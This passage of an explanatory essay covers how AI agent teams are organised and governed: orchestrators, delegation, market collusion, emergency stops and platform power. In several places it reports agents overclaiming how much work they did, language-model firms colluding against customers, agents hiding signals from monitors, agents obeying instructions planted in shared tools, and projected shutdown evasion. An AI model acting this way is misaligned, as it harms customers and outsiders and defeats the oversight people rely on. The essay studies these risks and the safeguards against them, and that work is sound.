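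The preassigned teams had no leader agent, so the experiment did not compare teams with a boss to teams without one. Before work began, a short program used a complete list of which piece depended on which to assign each chain of dependent tasks to a single agent. It did no managing afterwards. The result shows that a good plan is valuable, and equals could follow one as easily as subordinates. On most real projects, though, nobody has a complete list at the start, so someone has to work it out.

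### Locks, tests and hundreds of programmers

Cursor, which sells AI coding software, faced that problem on a much larger scale when it ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project. The agents wrote over a million lines of code. According to Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the company at first thought planning ahead would be too rigid.

It therefore began with equal agents. To prevent collisions, an agent had to take a lock, which reserves something for one agent until it has finished. *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a second-hand summary, reports that some agents did not release their locks or failed while holding them, and that twenty agents got only as much work done as two or three would have.

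Cursor then dropped the locks. Any agent could read freely, but its change failed if the data had changed since the agent read it. This was less fragile, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits instead. No agent was responsible for getting a whole feature to work.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes the hierarchy that Cursor ended up with. Planners and sub-planners create the tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is finished. Agents running on OpenAI models spent a week building a web browser without human help, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (Goldman, 2026). Cursor's chief executive said that it "kind of works". By February, the company was offering customers long-running agents based on this research (Cursor, *Expanding our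 long-running agents research preview*, 2026).

Cursor's account is an engineering story, not a controlled experiment, and Cursor benefits if people are impressed by it. But the trouble with equal agents is believable, because locks only control when an agent can use a file and don't assign anyone the hard job.

Shared tests have a similar limit. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave every team tests that any agent could run at any time, so agents could check code without asking a leader. The teams also had file locks, and agents couldn't claim a task until the earlier ones were complete. Self-organised teams still did badly. A lock keeps two agents from writing to a file at the same moment, but it doesn't stop the second from overwriting the first one's work a minute later.

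Tests and locks can therefore do some of an orchestrator's checking and scheduling without directing the agents, much as an exchange layer does. How much they help is unclear, because both the preassigned and the self-organised teams had them. Assigning tasks seems to be the part of an orchestrator's job that they can't do.

### Settings between a leader and none

A firm can choose an arrangement between a leader who decides everything and no leader at all. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen settings on a scale from 0 to 1, using five agents that all ran on the model Qwen3-Next-80B.

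At a setting of 0, a single controller plans the work, picks the agents and reviews what they do. At 1, there is no controller, and whichever agent has the task can do it, split it or pass it to a neighbour. At every setting in between, a coordinator divides the problem and sends each piece at random to either the controlled or the leaderless system. Settings up to 0.5 use small pieces, and those above it use larger ones. For example, each piece has an even chance of going to either system at both 0.25 and 0.75, but the pieces are larger at 0.75.

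The agents had practised on other problems from BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. For one of the tests on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, they had practised on MMLU-Pro instead.

| Problems | Controller (0) | Best setting in between | No leader (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH puzzles | 22% | 89% | 95% |
| AIME competition mathematics | 62% | 67% | 48% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on BBH | 66% | 86% | 84% |
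| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 71% | 85% | 64% |
| RBench-T, graduate-level questions | 56% | 73% | 55% |
| SMFR, another reasoning set | 24% | 41% | 4% |

An intermediate setting did best in five of the six tests, but this isn't strong support for a compromise, because the best setting for SMFR was 0.0001, where almost every piece went to the controlled system. The main difference from 0 was that the coordinator divided the problem first. On BBH, moving from 0 to 0.0001 raised the score from 22% to 75%. Peng and colleagues therefore don't claim that mixing the two systems caused the gains.

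Only the last column has no leader, because all the settings in between also have a coordinator that divides the problem and combines the answers. The leaderless team won on the puzzles it had practised, perhaps because its agents had learned whom to pass work to. But after practising on MMLU-Pro, it averaged 64% over two runs that were almost 36 points apart, so practice does not guarantee good results.

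### Making each agent answer for what it delegates

In Cursor's flat team, no agent felt the consequences of leaving a hard job undone. One way to fix this without a leader is to make every agent responsible for the work it hands to others. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a system that does this. If agents A, C and E all belonged to one firm, it would work like this:

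1. A proposes that C clean a dataset. The proposal says what counts as finished, what C may use and when A needs the result.
2. C accepts, declines or asks for different terms. It owes nothing until the two agree.
3. C asks E to check the addresses, on the same basis. C must still deliver the whole file to A, and it must now supervise E as well.
4. E reports that its address service has stopped working. C can change the plan or find another agent, and it tells A if the problem affects what C has promised.
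5. C checks E's work against the agreed standard and delivers the file. A then checks the file and closes the commitment.

Each agent acts as an orchestrator for the agents it has asked to help, and no agent needs to see the whole plan. Chopra and Singh's commitments bind the agent that makes the promise, but here the agent that receives it also has duties, somewhat like a manager in Smith's contract net.

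Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on jobs in which they had divided the tools among the agents at random, so that no agent could finish alone. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the system scored 63.0 out of 100, and AgentVerse, the best of ten other systems, scored 44.3. With GPT-5.4, the system scored 72.8 and AgentVerse, again the runner-up, scored 66.5. AgentVerse coordinates agents by giving them roles and can partly rearrange the work as it goes.

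Agents differed most in what they did when a tool failed. Agents in another system, GPTSwarm, reported 95% of failures and changed what they were doing almost as often, but only about a third of those changes solved the problem. Agents with explicit responsibilities reported every failure, and 67% of their changes worked. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the duties of the agent that accepts a task, the score fell from 72.8 to 50.4. When they instead removed the duties of the agent that hands out the task, it fell to 60.4.

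This is the best evidence here that a team can do jobs that need real cooperation without a central orchestrator. However, it comes from the system's own designers and depends on the agents acting in good faith. If E fails, C can replace it, which is enough when E has made an honest mistake. But if E belonged to another firm and had taken C's money, C would still need a way to get the money back.

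### What each agent gets to see

A more basic flaw in many comparisons of teams is that they change what the agents know as well as how the agents are organised. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) make this point in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, crediting it to Ao and colleagues. Suppose a team with an orchestrator predicts elections better than a single agent, but the team could run ten web searches and the single agent only three. The extra searches may explain the whole difference.

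Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say they know of no published study that avoids the problem. That seems a little harsh on Kim and colleagues, who kept tools, instructions and budgets equal. But it may apply to Nguyen and colleagues' system based on responsibilities, which normally gave the task to all the agents at the start. When only the most relevant agent received it, the score with GPT-5.4 fell from 72.8 to 61.5, below AgentVerse's 66.5. Some of the system's lead may therefore come from giving every agent the task.

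For their own test, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had agents running Claude Opus 4.6 answer 100 questions from a prediction market, with web search turned off. They organised the agents in five ways, including a debate, a chain of specialists and a team with an orchestrator. The model, tools and basic instructions stayed the same, though some structures used over three times as many tokens as others. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no structure significantly better than any other. But they estimated that they would need about 350 questions to detect the kind of difference they were looking for, so the result doesn't show that structure is unimportant.

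Teams of agents can also lose information when one agent reports to another. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes an argument by Tran and Kiela, who treat messages between agents as a chain and apply a standard theorem of information theory. The theorem implies that a summary can't contain more information about the task than the material it summarises. The agent receiving a report therefore can't get more information about the task than the report contains unless it looks for itself.

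Delegation can fail when an orchestrator knows less than the agents it directs. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about events after the orchestrator's training ended. Delegating could make the answers much less accurate, while the same model did much better when it used the search tools directly. Often the orchestrator distorted the question when passing it on, or the agents failed to keep and use what they had found. Overall, delegating did not consistently improve accuracy.

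An orchestrator that has to describe a situation it doesn't understand is in much the same position as Hayek's central planner. The orchestrator would do better to pass on the user's question word for word.

### Whether newer models change the result

All the models in these controlled comparisons of team structures have since been surpassed. Kim and colleagues report that the same structures tended to come out ahead with newer models that were not in their original analysis, which suggests that the findings about which kind of team to use still hold. But if extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, better models will leave fewer tasks where a team helps. Teams would still be useful for finishing sooner, or for jobs that are too big for one agent.

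Newer agents might also waste less effort on coordination. When Mieczkowski and colleagues assigned the tasks in advance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short of Amdahl's limit on the most divisible work, while the other two models did. Nobody seems to have repeated the self-organised version with a much stronger model, and the self-organised result is the one most likely to change.

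Agents' work still needs checking, even as models improve. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which covers models as recent as Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, includes an experiment on agents that had to review large collections of files. The agent had to use helpers in half of the 1,200 runs and work alone in the rest. All six models got through more of the material with helpers, but when they didn't finish, their reports could still be misleading about how much they had covered. A firm that puts one agent in charge of the others should therefore keep its own record of which files they opened.

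## Harm to people outside the agreement

A team of agents can do exactly what its owners want and still harm other people. In the data trade, A gets a good file, B gets 70, and according to the records both kept their word. The people whose details are in the file may strongly object to the trade, but they have no account on the exchange layer, no deposit to claim and no contract to enforce.

B could partly protect them. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents handle placeholders instead of names and dates of birth, while separate software fills in only the details that the recipient has permission to see. But B's firm can't take the file back after the sale or control what A does with it. Files that seem harmless can also reveal much more when combined. If A buys addresses from B and a list of pharmacy deliveries from another seller, it may be able to work out who is ill, although neither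 seller broke a promise. A and B both profit from the sale, so they have little reason to protect these people unless a privacy law makes them.

### Agents that cooperate against customers

Sellers' agents can also harm customers by cooperating with each other. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested ways to prevent this among language-model agents in a Cournot market, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Firms can therefore earn more if they all produce less, but customers then pay more.

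The experiment had two firms and two goods, and the worry was that each firm would take one good and leave the other to its rival. It followed an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. On that study's figures, dividing the market perfectly would have these effects:

| | Units of each good sold | Price | Each firm's profit per round |
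|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete in both goods | 73 | 63.33 | 1,444 |
| Each firm sells only its cheaper good | 60 | 70 | 1,800 |

A firm could gain 200 in one round by breaking this arrangement and selling 20 units of its rival's good. If the rival then went back to competing, the firm would lose 356 in every later round. By the same condition that kept B honest, both firms do better to keep the arrangement if they value profit in the next round at least 36% as much as profit now. The prospect of future dealings can therefore sustain both honest partnerships and cartels.

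The agents couldn't send each other messages, but they could see up to 30 past rounds of prices, output and profits, and they kept notes. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against themselves and against each other, which made six pairings. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets under each of three conditions:

- With no rules, the agents simply tried to maximise profit.
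- With a written prohibition, their instructions forbade them to collude or divide the market, but nobody enforced this.
- With enforced public rules, a program checked output and market shares for signs of collusion, and another applied penalties from a published list. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last resort was suspension. Firms that improved for two rounds earned a credit that could reduce a fine by one step.

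| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Markets with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made hardly any difference overall, and when GPT-5 Mini played itself, the average score worsened from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairings, but the program had to act in 81 of the 90 markets, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

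By Lin and colleagues' figures, a firm gains 356 a round by colluding, and the lowest fine would take 630. That fine deters a firm only if it expects to pay it in at least about 56% of rounds. If the fine took the firm's whole profit of 1,800, a 20% chance of paying it would be enough.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about what customers would gain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion by how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each good, and the program looked for the same two signs. The agents may have learned to avoid these signs without competing much harder, and profits may have fallen partly because of the fines. A divided market also doesn't always have high prices. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, firms often settled on roughly 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If two firms did this with opposite goods, 85 units of each good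 would reach the market and the price would be 57.50, below the competitive price.

Still, monitoring output rather than conversations is a good idea. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could hide signals in their word choice or bid timing, so someone who only reads their messages could miss a cartel. Real enforcement would be harder than in the experiment, where a firm couldn't escape a fine by moving to another market. A platform that takes a percentage of every sale may also benefit from high prices. The enforcer therefore needs to answer to someone other than the sellers and the platform, as a competition regulator does.

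### Failures that no owner can see

A regulator can examine a single market for signs of price-fixing, but in what Reid and colleagues call open environments, agents deal with strangers under no common rules and nobody can observe the whole system. Some of the failures they describe have already happened, and others are projections.

| Failure | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One party poses as many agents | Observed | Researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook |
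| Harmful instructions spread through shared tools | Observed | Confirmed incidents, and successful attacks in experiments |
| Many agents react to one signal and cause a crash | Observed with older software | Trading programs contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash, which briefly wiped about $1 trillion off US shares |
| One hostile agent misleads a group | Seen in experiments | Groups' accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points |
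| Capable agents gain lasting control of shared services | Projected | Better agents get better deals in tests, but nobody has shown that the advantage keeps growing |
| Agents copy themselves and evade shutdown | Projected | No cases in open environments |
| Agents' messages to each other become unreadable to people | Projected | No cases across a whole population |

Even a careful owner can be harmed through a tool its agents share with others. Suppose agents at fifty firms use the same translation service, and an attacker adds hidden instructions to its replies. Some agents obey the instructions, and others pass them on in summaries. Each firm notices at most a small oddity in its own records and has no reason to connect it with anything at the other firms. A firm that finds the cause can switch off only its own agents.

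People may also know less and less about what these tools contain. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute on tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. The share of those tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

Software could do some of the monitoring. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, simulated a system that logs agents' actions, detects harmful patterns, traces them to particular agents and intervenes. When a tenth of the agents were hostile, the agent it ranked as the most likely source was the right one 97% of the time on average. But in the median setting it reduced the share of compromised interactions by only 11.9%, which would take a share of 10% down to about 8.8%. The system could also change an agent's rewards or decision rules, which few owners would let a stranger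 do.

### Who would operate the emergency stop

Another approach is to limit how far a failure can spread. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents trade in a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets with controlled connections to the human economy. The agents could have their own currency, and people could supervise its exchange for ordinary money. A crash inside the sandbox would then be less likely to cause people outside it to lose money.

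A sealed market would be useless, because its agents couldn't buy or deliver anything people want. But every connection to the outside can also let harm spread beyond the market. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor decides how open the agent economy is. If nine platforms supervise currency exchange and a tenth doesn't, agents that want to trade faster can use the tenth. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without deliberate effort, the agent economy will emerge by accident and be very open.

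Under the safeguards described in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and auditors could consult a tamper-proof record of its decisions and transactions. Agents would also pay for some harm to others. For example, near-copies in a shared database make searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so an agent would pay more to add a record that is 95% redundant. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would put up a deposit, which could go to the injured party if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. This would give outsiders a source of compensation that an ordinary exchange layer doesn't, although the deposit would have to be large enough to cover the harm.

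The emergency stops would resemble the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. A sudden jump in transactions or a group of agents taking an unusual share of the computing power might trigger one. The system could first slow a few agents down or charge them more. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential activity until someone worked out what was wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to have the power to intervene, along with automated systems that can react faster than people. They don't say who would appoint these bodies, and the obvious candidates to intervene each have a weakness. Owners can stop only their own agents. A platform can stop its own market, but it loses fees while trading is paused. A government can give orders to every platform in its territory but not to those abroad, and it may act too slowly. If the number of affected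 agents doubles every minute, one becomes about 1,000 in ten minutes and about a million in twenty.

Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint stop. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator from claims by businesses that lost money in a stop it ordered. A stop can do damage, for example if it comes after A has paid but before B has delivered. It can also be incomplete, because if C has hired another agent on a different platform, stopping C leaves that agent running.

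The most workable arrangement is probably for each large platform to run an automatic stop on its own system. A law would set the triggers, require platforms to share alarms and protect platforms that act in good faith. People would settle the rules in advance and review each stop afterwards. An authority would have to make rules for the platforms, but nobody would need to direct the agents' daily work.

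### Losses too large to pay for

Agents could also use a shared message channel to attack outsiders. For example, hundreds of them might coordinate a break-in at a power company and cause a regional blackout.

An owner can't lose more than they have, whether through a forfeited deposit or a lawsuit. If an owner has assets *W* and a disaster has probability *p*, the owner's expected loss is at most *pW*, however many people the disaster would hurt.

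Suppose a firm with assets of 1 million can gain 50,000 by skipping a safety check, but skipping it creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 billion in damage. The expected damage to everyone is 10 million, but the firm can expect to lose only 1,000, so it skips the check. Doubling the legal damages to 20 billion would not change its decision, because it can't pay more than 1 million. A firm that cared only about money would skip the check even if it cost only 2,000 and removed the whole risk.

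Tomašev and colleagues propose insurance with higher premiums for riskier agents, which helps a great deal in some cases. If the firm had to insure itself for 1 billion, the premium would have to be about 1 million to cover the expected claims, and the firm would no longer gain 50,000 by skipping the check.

However, the insurer has to know how big the risk is, and nobody has good statistics on disasters that have never happened. If the insurer thought the chance was 1 in 100,000, it might charge only 10,000, and the firm would go ahead. Many firms also run agents on the same few models, so one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once and bankrupt the insurer. Above all, money can't compensate people who have died, and a person who wants to cause a disaster won't be deterred by the premium.

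Society therefore has to prevent such acts instead of pricing them. Even Krier, who would leave most conflicts to bargaining, wants the state to forbid them. Tomašev and colleagues would let only certified agents take high-stakes actions, and would restrict the computing power of a group whose abilities suddenly increased. Neither an exchange layer nor a voluntary federation can impose such limits on people who refuse them.

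### When the authority fails

Defenders of decentralised systems can reply that central authorities also fail, and that their failures affect more people. A bad threshold for an emergency stop harms only one platform's users if only that platform uses it, but if a world regulator applies it everywhere, every market may shut down at once, or none may shut down when they should. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their safeguards need some central infrastructure, and warn that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture it and disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

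This is a strong argument against relying on a single overseer. Suppose an overseer misses 10% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 1% of days. The results for three overseers depend on how many have to agree before trading stops:

| Who can order a stop | Emergencies missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| A single overseer | 10% | About 4 a year |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | About 11 a year |
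| Any two of three | 2.8% | About 1 in nine years |

A reasonable compromise is to let any one of the three overseers order a short pause and require two to extend it. But the figures depend on the overseers making mistakes independently. If all three rely on the same AI model, they may all miss the same emergency, and having three would add very little.

The reply is weaker against an authority with narrow powers. An overseer that can only pause dangerous activity for an hour can do much less harm than one that assigns work, sets prices and controls every agent's account. And relying on thousands of separate owners to prevent catastrophic acts doesn't keep the damage small, because one careless or malicious owner may be enough to cause a disaster for everyone. But the power to pause can still be abused. A platform that could stop its rivals' agents for an hour on the busiest shopping day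 of the year might get what it wanted just by threatening to do so.

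## Whether an exchange layer turns into an authority

A platform that can stop its rivals' agents is a kind of authority, even if it started by only passing messages. Some philosophers and economists think a government could arise in a similar way, from private services that nobody meant to become one. If so, people who choose a thin exchange layer may get an authority anyway, without having agreed on its powers.

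### From hired guards to a minimal state

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It starts with people who have rights but no government:

1. People band together to defend each other. Being always on call is tiresome, so some of them go into business as protective agencies, which judge complaints and punish wrongs for a fee.
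2. Sometimes the clients of two agencies quarrel, and the agencies disagree about who is right.
3. If the agencies fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients switch to it. If each wins near its own base, each ends up with its own territory. If they are evenly matched, they tire of fighting and set up a joint court.
4. In all three cases, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system for judging disputes. Nozick calls this the dominant protective association.
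5. The association forbids outsiders to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Only the association is strong enough to impose such a rule.
6. Outsiders can then no longer enforce their own rights against its clients, so it owes them compensation. The cheapest way to compensate them is to protect them too. Once it protects everyone in its territory, it is a minimal state.

Dispute services for agents could go through the first four steps without violence. Suppose A's service treats it as fraud when a fifth of the records in a file are duplicates, and B's service doesn't. If nine in ten buyers use A's service, most buyers will avoid B until B switches to A's service or B's own service adopts the same rule.

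Step 6 is much less convincing as a prediction. Nozick wanted to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights, so he asked what the association would owe outsiders. A company that runs the dominant registry of agents could shut out unlisted agents and pay them nothing.

### Whether cooperation leads to collusion

The economist Tyler Cowen thought that protective agencies might also form a government on purpose. In *Law as a Public Good* (1992), he starts from the fact that these agencies need each other. Shoppers don't mind if their supermarket is in a price war, but nobody wants to hire an agency whose rulings the others ignore. The agencies therefore have to form a network that settles disputes and can punish members that defy it.

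Cowen worries that the network can use the same punishment against a member that cuts its prices or against a new competitor. Cartels usually collapse because members cheat or newcomers undercut them. But neither can win customers if the network refuses to deal with them, so the members could divide up the market and start collecting taxes.

Suppose B makes ten sales a week through a network, with a profit of 20 on each before the network's fee. A new network charges nothing, but only one buyer in twenty uses it, so B would make about 10 a week there instead of 200. The old network can therefore charge B almost 190 a week before B would gain by moving. B could avoid having to choose by joining both, and if enough traders did so, the new network would grow. The old network can prevent this by expelling anyone who joins its rival.

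Friedman (1994) disagreed in *Law as a Private Good*. By Cowen's account, he thought that outlaw agencies would lose their customers without any help from a network, and that there would be too many agencies to collude. In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen doubts that customers would desert an agency that promised never to hand them over for trial. He also points out that today's police forces and local governments collude even though there are many of them. In his view, what matters is how many bodies can give a final ruling. The point holds for agents too, since a thousand dispute services would offer little choice if they all relied on one registry's blacklist.

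The best reply to Cowen distinguishes two kinds of boycott. Caplan's *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993) calls a boycott self-interested if each member gains by taking part, and altruistic if members take part at their own expense. Agent A benefits from avoiding a known cheat, so that boycott is self-interested. But if an honest outsider offers A a dataset for 60 that members sell for 70, A loses 10 by refusing and buying from a member, and only the sellers in the network benefit. Caplan and Stringham's *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003) uses this distinction to argue that a network can keep order without being able to collude, because dispute settlement is self-enforcing and collusion is not.

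Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept that colluding is harder than settling disputes, but think it is only slightly harder. In their model, two agencies each want the other to back down, though either would rather back down than fight. An arbitrator can tell them who should back down in a given dispute. But the agencies need to agree on who the arbitrators are, which rules apply, who may join the network, and what happens to a member that ignores a ruling. A network that can decide all this can also vote to keep newcomers out. It might refuse to arbitrate with them, or offer them arbitrators who favour its own members.

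The network could also threaten to expel members who deal with outsiders. If A's future purchases from the network are worth 270, as in the earlier example of weekly sales, then a 4% chance of expulsion is enough to stop A from taking the cheaper dataset. The threat fails if the other members don't want to expel A, since they would lose a customer. Cowen and Sutter concede that a network might struggle to fix prices for this reason, at least at first.

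History supports both sides. Cowen and Sutter describe medieval guilds that organised boycotts of cities whose princes seized merchants' goods. A few merchants could have made a large profit by breaking a boycott, so the guilds threatened to expel any who did. Many guilds later used their power to keep out competitors. Similarly, American colleges founded the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) in the early 1900s to make football less violent, and it later limited what colleges could pay their players.

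The outcome was better in nineteenth-century American banking. Banks set up clearinghouses, which settled payments between them, audited members, fined those that broke the rules, and could expel them, but members could also leave. *In Pre-Antitrust U.S. Banking, Networks (Clearinghouses) Arose* (2020) reprints a passage by Caplan and Stringham about the Suffolk system in New England. Members grew tired of the high-handed bank that ran the system, and when a rival opened in 1858, many of them switched to it.

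### How agents differ from protection firms

Caplan also asked what makes some networks strong enough to enforce an altruistic boycott. He gives Visa as an example of a strong network, because no bank could easily set up a credit card by itself, and the American Economic Association as a weak one, because most economists could leave it with little harm to their careers. The table applies his main criteria to agents.

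| A network is stronger if | Does this apply to agents? |
|---|---|
| Members make many small deals with many partners | Yes, if they trade as often as their supporters expect |
| It provides services, such as Visa's central computer | Yes for registries and payment networks, but not for a message format |
| Its rules are designed instead of growing out of custom | Yes, and they need frequent updates |
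| Members have little other business | It varies, since an agent may also work for its owner or use other networks |
| It can easily see who breaks ranks | Yes, if it keeps a record of every trade |

Caplan thought protection firms would form a weak network by nearly every measure, because most crime is local and each case is different. AI agents look much more like Visa's members, so his optimism about protection firms doesn't apply to them.

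But agents can switch providers more easily than people can. Nozick's clients need protection where they live, whereas an agent has no territory and its owner could list it in five registries in a few seconds. If one registry doubled its fee, B could drop it and keep selling through the other four.

An owner could put a copy of B on every network, but a network has to link each copy to its owner to catch cheats and keep reputations reliable. It can then expel every copy if one joins a rival, which makes copying less helpful than it seems. Cowen's argument is therefore most worrying for agents when a network keeps the only good record of who is trustworthy and can forbid its members to use another network.

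Competition between networks doesn't guarantee protection either. Caplan and Stringham cite Visa and Mastercard, which were then non-profit associations of thousands of banks that competed for cardholders. Both networks have since become companies with shareholders. Caplan had also wondered whether competition within such networks survived only because American law prohibits price-fixing.

### Who has the votes in blockchain organisations

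Supporters of thin layers often hope to avoid these problems by putting the rules in code and letting users vote on changes. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) does this by letting its members, the holders of its governance tokens, vote on how to manage a set of blockchain programs, such as an exchange for swapping tokens. The programs can run by themselves, but someone has to fix bugs, set fees and spend the money the organisation collects.

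*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 active DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain that had large treasuries and were open to anyone. It looks at the programs that control voting and at who held the tokens on 1 September 2025. In 39 of the 48, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power.

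Counting wallets can misstate how concentrated power is. Someone with ten wallets would make power look more dispersed than it is, while an exchange's wallet may contain tokens that belong to thousands of customers. The figures also come from a single date, so they can't show whether power became more concentrated over time. DAOs allocate votes by token rather than by person, so the rich had more votes from the start.

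The study is more useful for explaining how safeguards add to the concentration. Three of them matter most:

- **Registration.** In 36 of the DAOs, owners have to register their tokens before they can vote, which helps to exclude tokens that shouldn't have a vote. On average only 21% of eligible tokens are registered. Many of the others sit in exchanges, which mostly don't pass on votes to their customers.
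- **Locking.** Fifteen DAOs make voters lock up their tokens, so that nobody can buy a majority, vote to empty the treasury, and sell the next day. None of the 15 has suffered an attack of this kind.
- **Delegation.** People who don't have time to vote can give their votes to someone else. In a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates had a combined share more than 5 percentage points higher than the ten largest direct voters. In one of them, Gitcoin, the gap was 19.5 points.

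Locking had the most striking effect. Curve, an exchange, gives the most votes and the largest share of its profits to people who lock their tokens for four years. Most people don't want to wait that long, so a company called Convex locks the tokens for them and gives them a substitute they can sell at any time. Convex passes most of the profits on to the owners but keeps the votes. It now has 53% of the voting power in Curve and 46% in another DAO, Frax. Similar firms have 57% in Angle and 65% in Balancer.

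People handed over these votes voluntarily. About 38% of Curve's tokens are locked. If every locked token carried the same weight, Convex could control Curve with about 20% of all Curve tokens. Convex's case is close to Nozick's story, in which people individually choose a convenient service and together create a ruler. It differs from Cowen's story because Convex didn't need to boycott anyone.

People can also hold power by controlling which proposals reach voters or whether the result is carried out. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) found in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that 13 of the same 48 DAOs let only selected people make proposals. Half of the DAOs hold their votes outside the blockchain, which makes voting free and increases turnout, but they have to trust someone to carry out the result. At Maker, anyone can submit a proposal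 to the program, but the website that voters use displays only the ones its core team puts forward.

Some of these restrictions are sensible. In a DAO called Synthetify, an attacker got enough votes to transfer the whole treasury to himself. After an attack like that, members have good reason to want someone with a veto. An exchange layer for agents will face the same pressure, because each new fraud will be a reason to give the layer's operator another power.

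Pahari and colleagues recommend letting a wallet split its votes among several delegates. Exchanges could then pass votes back to their customers, much as stockbrokers do for shareholders. Delegation didn't concentrate power in the 0x Protocol, which is encouraging, but that is the only DAO in the study that already allows such splitting.

### Big servers on open networks

In a federated social network such as Mastodon, users join one of many servers, each of which stores its users' data and sets its own rules. The servers can exchange messages because they follow the same protocol. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (Légitime and Suresh, 2026) describes such networks as centralised within each server but decentralised overall. It suggests asking whether a single authority could shut down the whole system.

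A network with many servers can still concentrate power in a few of them. Suppose three of a network's 1,000 servers have 80% of the users. None of the three could shut down the network, but if they all blocked a small server, its users could reach only a fifth of the people they could reach before. The share of users on the largest few servers is therefore a better measure of power than the number of servers.

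Email shows that an operator can have this kind of power without controlling the protocol. Anyone can run a mail server, and no company owns the standards. But since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate their messages, offer an easy way to unsubscribe, and keep spam complaints low. Senders who refuse can still use email, but their messages might not reach Gmail users. The rules are reasonable and reduce spam, but Google could impose them without anyone else's approval.

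People do sometimes leave a platform, as millions did when they moved from Twitter to Mastodon and Meta's Threads after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. However, Légitime and Suresh note that decentralised networks have still not reached the mainstream, partly because they are complicated to use. Agents would handle the complexity better than people do, but they would still have to use the platforms their customers use.

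### Who controls the agent protocols

The companies that created the main agent protocols no longer own them outright. The Linux Foundation took over A2A from Google in 2025. That December, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave it MCP. The large AI developers still have a lot of influence because they supply money and engineers, and because their products determine which features people use.

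Control over a standard gives these bodies fairly little power over B. They can change the message format, which would force B's owner to update its software, but they can't take B's money or stop a buyer from dealing with it. They also publish the specifications openly, so developers who dislike a change can keep the old version or start a rival one. Blockchain users have done this several times, as when Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin and Ethereum Classic split from Ethereum after disagreements about the rules. But a rival version is useful only if enough people adopt it.

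The firms and programs that put the standards to use can do much more to B:

| Who | What they can do to B | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| A registry's operator, or whoever can change its code | Remove B or hide its record | Other registries that buyers consult |
| A card network | Refuse B's payments or reverse them | Other ways to pay, courts and regulators |
| The issuer of a digital currency | Freeze B's balance | Other currencies, courts and regulators |
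| The company behind a popular assistant | Leave B out of the results it shows buyers | Buyers who switch to another assistant |

Blockchain payments can still be subject to this kind of control. The x402 protocol is open, but people often use it to pay in USDC, a token worth one dollar whose issuer, Circle, can freeze the tokens at any address. The developers of assistants may turn out to be even more powerful, because an assistant, like Maker's website, can control which choices people see even if the layer underneath is open to everyone.

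### Making it possible to leave

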